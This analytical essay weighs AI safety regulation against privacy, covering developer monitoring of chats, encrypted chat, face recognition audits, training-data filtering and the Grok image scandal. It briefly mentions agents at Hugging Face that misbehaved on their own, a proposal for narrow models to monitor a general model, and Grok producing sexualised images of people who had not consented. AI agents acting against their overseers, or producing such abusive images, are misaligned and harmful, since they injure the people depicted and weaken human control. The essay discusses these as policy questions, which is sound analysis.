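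Supporters reply that the laws target rare and severe outcomes, and that other laws can deal with everyday failures. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A scoring program used by one state agency is unlikely to cause harm on that scale.

Speed separates the two kinds of system better than severity does, since Robodebt's illegitimate debts also came to more than US$1 billion. Robodebt did its damage over four years, while critics objected and ministers could have stopped it on any day. An attack by capable agents may be over before anyone who could stop it knows it has begun, and a pandemic can't be switched off as a program can. That is a good reason to require tests before release for a few models and not for every program.

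The DeepSeek calculation is a stronger objection to these laws than Robodebt, because a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and cause the kind of disaster the laws are meant to prevent. The threshold is best used to decide which models developers must test first, and a regulator should be able to add others when their capabilities become known, as the EU can. The EU's AI Act also puts duties on systems used for purposes such as hiring and welfare, regardless of how much computing power went into them.

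## Where the two policy approaches conflict and where they need each other

Some safeguards against misuse work by collecting data about people. A developer has to examine conversations to catch a fraudster who drafts scam messages with a chatbot, and it has to recognise banned users who return under new accounts. A regulator committed to data minimisation might object to both. In other cases the two approaches depend on each other, as when a developer limits what a model can do by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

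### Marlinspike's objection

In an interview published in November 2026, Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, said AI companies were building "a machinery of mass surveillance" bigger and more efficient than any before it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, he said the companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers. He said that talking to an assistant feels like talking to a friend, but that many other people are in the room.

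Marlinspike would rather have companies monitor the models. A developer would train narrow models that each recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check its general-purpose model. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, raised the Hugging Face attack and asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts. Marlinspike said it does.

His proposal suits cases of misalignment like the one at Hugging Face, where the problem was the agents' own conduct. A developer can inspect its agents without reading anyone's private messages. The proposal would do much less about misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about phishing, a harmful message can look ordinary. Anthropic could describe the French-speaking seller of stolen telecom records only because it had looked at how that person used Claude.

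Marlinspike might accept this drawback. According to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, he thinks law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect.

### What developers monitor and keep

Safety classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for misuse and flag suspicious conversations, are now standard for frontier models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small trained team. The team can ban the account, and may tell the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to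 community safety* adds that the company tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and that people can appeal.

A company may keep safety records longer than ordinary ones. In 2025 Anthropic normally deleted chats within 30 days if the user didn't allow training on them. But if its classifiers had flagged a chat, it could keep the chat for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

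Identity checks create another store of data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had been handling for users who appealed against decisions about their age. The classifiers can leak data too. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out whether a particular conversation was used to train a classifier. The attack works best on cases where the classifier's confidence is low, and it exposes people who wrote to a chatbot while vulnerable. Filtering the training conversations by content didn't prevent the attack, but adding random noise to the classifier's output helped.

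But safety isn't the only reason people at these companies read chats. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside 'Project Lily'* to show that humans also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, separately from the safety checks. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the reviewers look for patronising tones, sycophancy and too many emojis. They don't see usernames, but they may see a summary of the user's interests, and OpenAI admitted that its filter can miss personal details.

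Data law could separate the two practices that Marlinspike describes together. A regulator could let a company review conversations flagged for violence but require it to get permission before contractors grade anyone's chats for style. Users should at least know that people may read their chats. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing people.

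### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Public pressure in 2026 mostly pushed developers towards more reporting. On 10 February a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, but had not told the police.

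The monitoring had worked as intended up to that point. Automated systems flagged her messages about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* reports that some wanted to warn the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided that the messages did not show "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Osman's *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* reports that after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it would have gone to the police under its new guidelines. British Columbia is suing the company in California for failing to warn the authorities (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)).

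Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he sees chatbots as little different. Geist (2026) also argues that making companies liable for not reporting encourages them to watch their users more closely. The Tyee (2026) published a similar argument that better surveillance of users is the wrong answer, along with the claim that accepting OpenAI's voluntary pledges would make a binding law less likely.

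Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more innocent people to be flagged. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he gave the example of parents whom automated systems reported for photographing their child in the bath. To illustrate the possible scale with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and that a classifier flags 90 of them and one in 100,000 of the rest. Reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 12,000 harmless people to find the 90. If they wrongly referred 1% of those harmless people to the police, officers would visit 120 innocent people. If a lower threshold for referral raised the share to 5%, they would visit 600.

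Some people would accept 600 visits to stop even one massacre, but a report doesn't guarantee prevention. Police in British Columbia had already visited the suspect's home several times and had once temporarily removed guns from it.

### Chats that the provider can't read

Engineers can run a chatbot so that its provider never sees the conversation. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a system in which messages remain encrypted until they reach a secure enclave, a protected area inside the computer that runs the model. The user's device and the enclave first agree on a secret key. The enclave then proves that it is a genuine chip running in protected mode before the device sends any messages.

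*Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* reports that a simple version of private chat took 1.87 times as long as ordinary chat, but an improved prototype added only about 1% to the delay for models with more than 30 billion weights. Marlinspike's chatbot service, Confer, works on the same principle. Infobae's *El creador de Signal lanza un 'chatbot' de IA privado* (2026) reports that the key to a user's chat history stays on the user's device and that Confer doesn't train on chats.

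Cost is therefore a weak reason for providers to read every conversation. But a provider that can't read conversations loses the ability to review hundreds of requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the main advantages of hosting a model. Misuse of a private service is then about as hard to detect as misuse of an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer.

One possible compromise is to put the classifier inside the enclave and let out only an alarm. The Gemini researchers study probes, small programs that detect signs of misuse in a model's internal calculations and need less computation than a second model reading the text. A probe could in principle run inside an enclave. But human reviewers couldn't check an alarm without seeing the conversation, so the system would have to refuse requests or ban users automatically, and a wrongly banned user would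 have to reveal the chat to appeal.

Providers could also match monitoring to what a model can do. If a private service uses open-weight models, a criminal gains little from its privacy, because he could run the same models at home. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, so providers could reasonably require anyone who wants its full hacking skills to give up some privacy. Most people asking about a rash or a divorce don't need those skills and shouldn't have to accept the same monitoring. Agents are harder to handle this way, because checking their actions exposes the files and messages they work with. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes a way to audit agents while protecting that data.

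### Face recognition audits

Reducing errors in face recognition can increase surveillance. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

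The audit led all three companies to release new versions of their programs. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. But Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women.

To make face recognition work better, companies needed photographs of more varied faces. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data and begun collecting more. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million photographs from the picture-sharing site Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. NBC News found that the photographers and the people pictured hadn't known their photographs were being used this way. IBM had responded to a complaint about the technology's failures by extracting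 more data, without giving the people it wanted to treat fairly any say.

Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but training on more varied faces improves both. Accuracy protects innocent people from false matches, but it also helps the government in Dobbe's example, which wants to find members of a minority. If its cameras recognise 70 of every 100 members, a fairer system that recognises 99 would reduce the number who pass unnoticed from 30 to one. Raji, Gebru and others acknowledged this problem in *Saving Face* (2020) and pointed out that auditors who gather faces for a test can endanger the privacy of the groups they hope to protect.

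A rule on accuracy needs a separate rule on use. An accuracy standard alone would have improved Clearview AI's product without addressing the regulators' objection to its data collection.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Rules about training data can also limit capability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning about the subject. The researchers flagged documents with a list of keywords, used a classifier to decide which of those to remove, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text.

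The filtered models did about as well as ordinary ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering withstood this much better than safeguards added after training. This durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their refusals. Filtering also involves no surveillance, since the safeguard is in the model and the developer doesn't need to know who is asking.

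The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search engine could look up much of what its developer had removed. Filtering also probably won't work for hacking, if AISI is right that this skill comes from general programming ability. A developer could filter out accounts of famous attacks, but a programming assistant would still need that general ability.

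Similar proposals cover biological models, which learn from genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability. In February 2026 a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed keeping most biological data open but limiting access to a narrow class, such as new measurements that link changes in a virus's genes to how well it spreads.

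Health services already let approved researchers work on patient records in secure computer systems. Privacy regulators have decades of experience with such arrangements, which biosecurity officials could draw on. Biosecurity work could also help privacy regulators, because a developer that can search its training text for virology can search it for home addresses too, so it can't easily claim that removing personal details is impractical.

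### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress others in photographs. Grok is built into the social network X, where a user could ask it to edit a picture that someone else had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group hadn't seen the prompts, so it couldn't determine how many images were made from photographs of real people without their consent.

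On 9 January 2026 X began letting only paying subscribers generate images in public replies, and suggested that this would help hold abusers accountable, since subscribers give their names and payment details. Five days later it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user was a subscriber. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after they told it that the people shown didn't consent.

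Authorities in several countries acted under different laws, with these results by the end of March:

| Authority | Power it used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Investigation of X under the Online Safety Act | No decision |
| European Commission | Proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act | No decision |
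| UK and Irish data protection regulators | Investigations into the use of people's personal data | No decision |
| California's attorney general | Letter demanding that xAI stop, under state laws including those on fake pornography | No penalty |
| Court in Amsterdam | Order in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch group that fights online abuse | Ban in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day |

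The bluntest powers worked fastest, though the effect of the two blocks is hard to separate from that of public outrage and threats from larger markets. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading illegal images, but said it could not investigate the making of such images in the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

Under data law, an edited photograph of a real woman is still her personal data, so a regulator can ask what legal ground xAI had for processing it, wherever anyone later posted it. But the investigations were slow, and data law offered the women little protection beforehand, because they had good reasons to post ordinary photographs of themselves.

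The laws on frontier models didn't help in the Grok case, because SB 53 concerns catastrophes and the European Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The case was still about capability, as well as data and careless deployment. Fake nudes had existed for years, but X let everyone on the site make them in one step. xAI could have prevented most of the harm by refusing the requests, without collecting any more data. A stricter rule allowing edits only with the subject's consent would have been harder to apply, because xAI would have had to identify the people in each picture.

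### Whether safety crowds out privacy

Some critics think that talk of AI safety takes attention and political effort away from fighting data extraction. Brian Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, argued this after the US government adopted the language of "safe AI" in 2023. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023), he compares that language with President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that this promise made lawful state violence look legitimate, so reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen fears that activists who object to data extraction will similarly be left with audits, evaluations and risk reports, which leave the extraction in place.

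Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism from safety engineering in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They reject framings of risk "from AI" that distract from how harm arises in particular real systems, and they describe some auditing as a ritual that nobody has shown to reduce risk.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped privacy and copyright from its 2026 edition. In both cases a public body with a limited budget prioritized risks from capability over other risks.

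In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about its present harms. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, people were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

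This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two problems. It doesn't address Chen's concern, which is about the remedies politicians offer. A legislature can pass a law on only one problem even if voters worry about both. The participants also read headlines in a survey, which is a weak imitation of years of news coverage.

Researchers in each field mostly ignore the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main conferences on AI ethics and half from AI safety. They used a language model to rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and checked some of the ratings by hand. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. They found attempts to discredit the other field in only 32 papers,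 and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to contain one. Objections to collecting data without consent appeared almost entirely in ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ratings are approximate. Their first independent judgements agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read its reasons, which may have swayed them. The papers also can't show whether money spent on safety would otherwise have gone to privacy. But they suggest that open hostility is rare and that the usual harm from the division is missed work on problems that need both fields, such as monitoring that protects users.

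Chen's prediction also held up poorly for face recognition. Audits of gender classification led to technical fixes, as he would expect, but campaigners also used the results to argue for bans. In 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police without a national law. The protests may have mattered more than the audits, but the audits clearly hadn't confined the debate to accuracy.

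Attention to AI safety also doesn't explain why the United States lacks a federal privacy law, since the 2022 bill stalled before ChatGPT was released. A better test of Chen's claim would track how much time and money legislators and regulators spent on each problem before and after safety became popular. Nobody seems to have done this.
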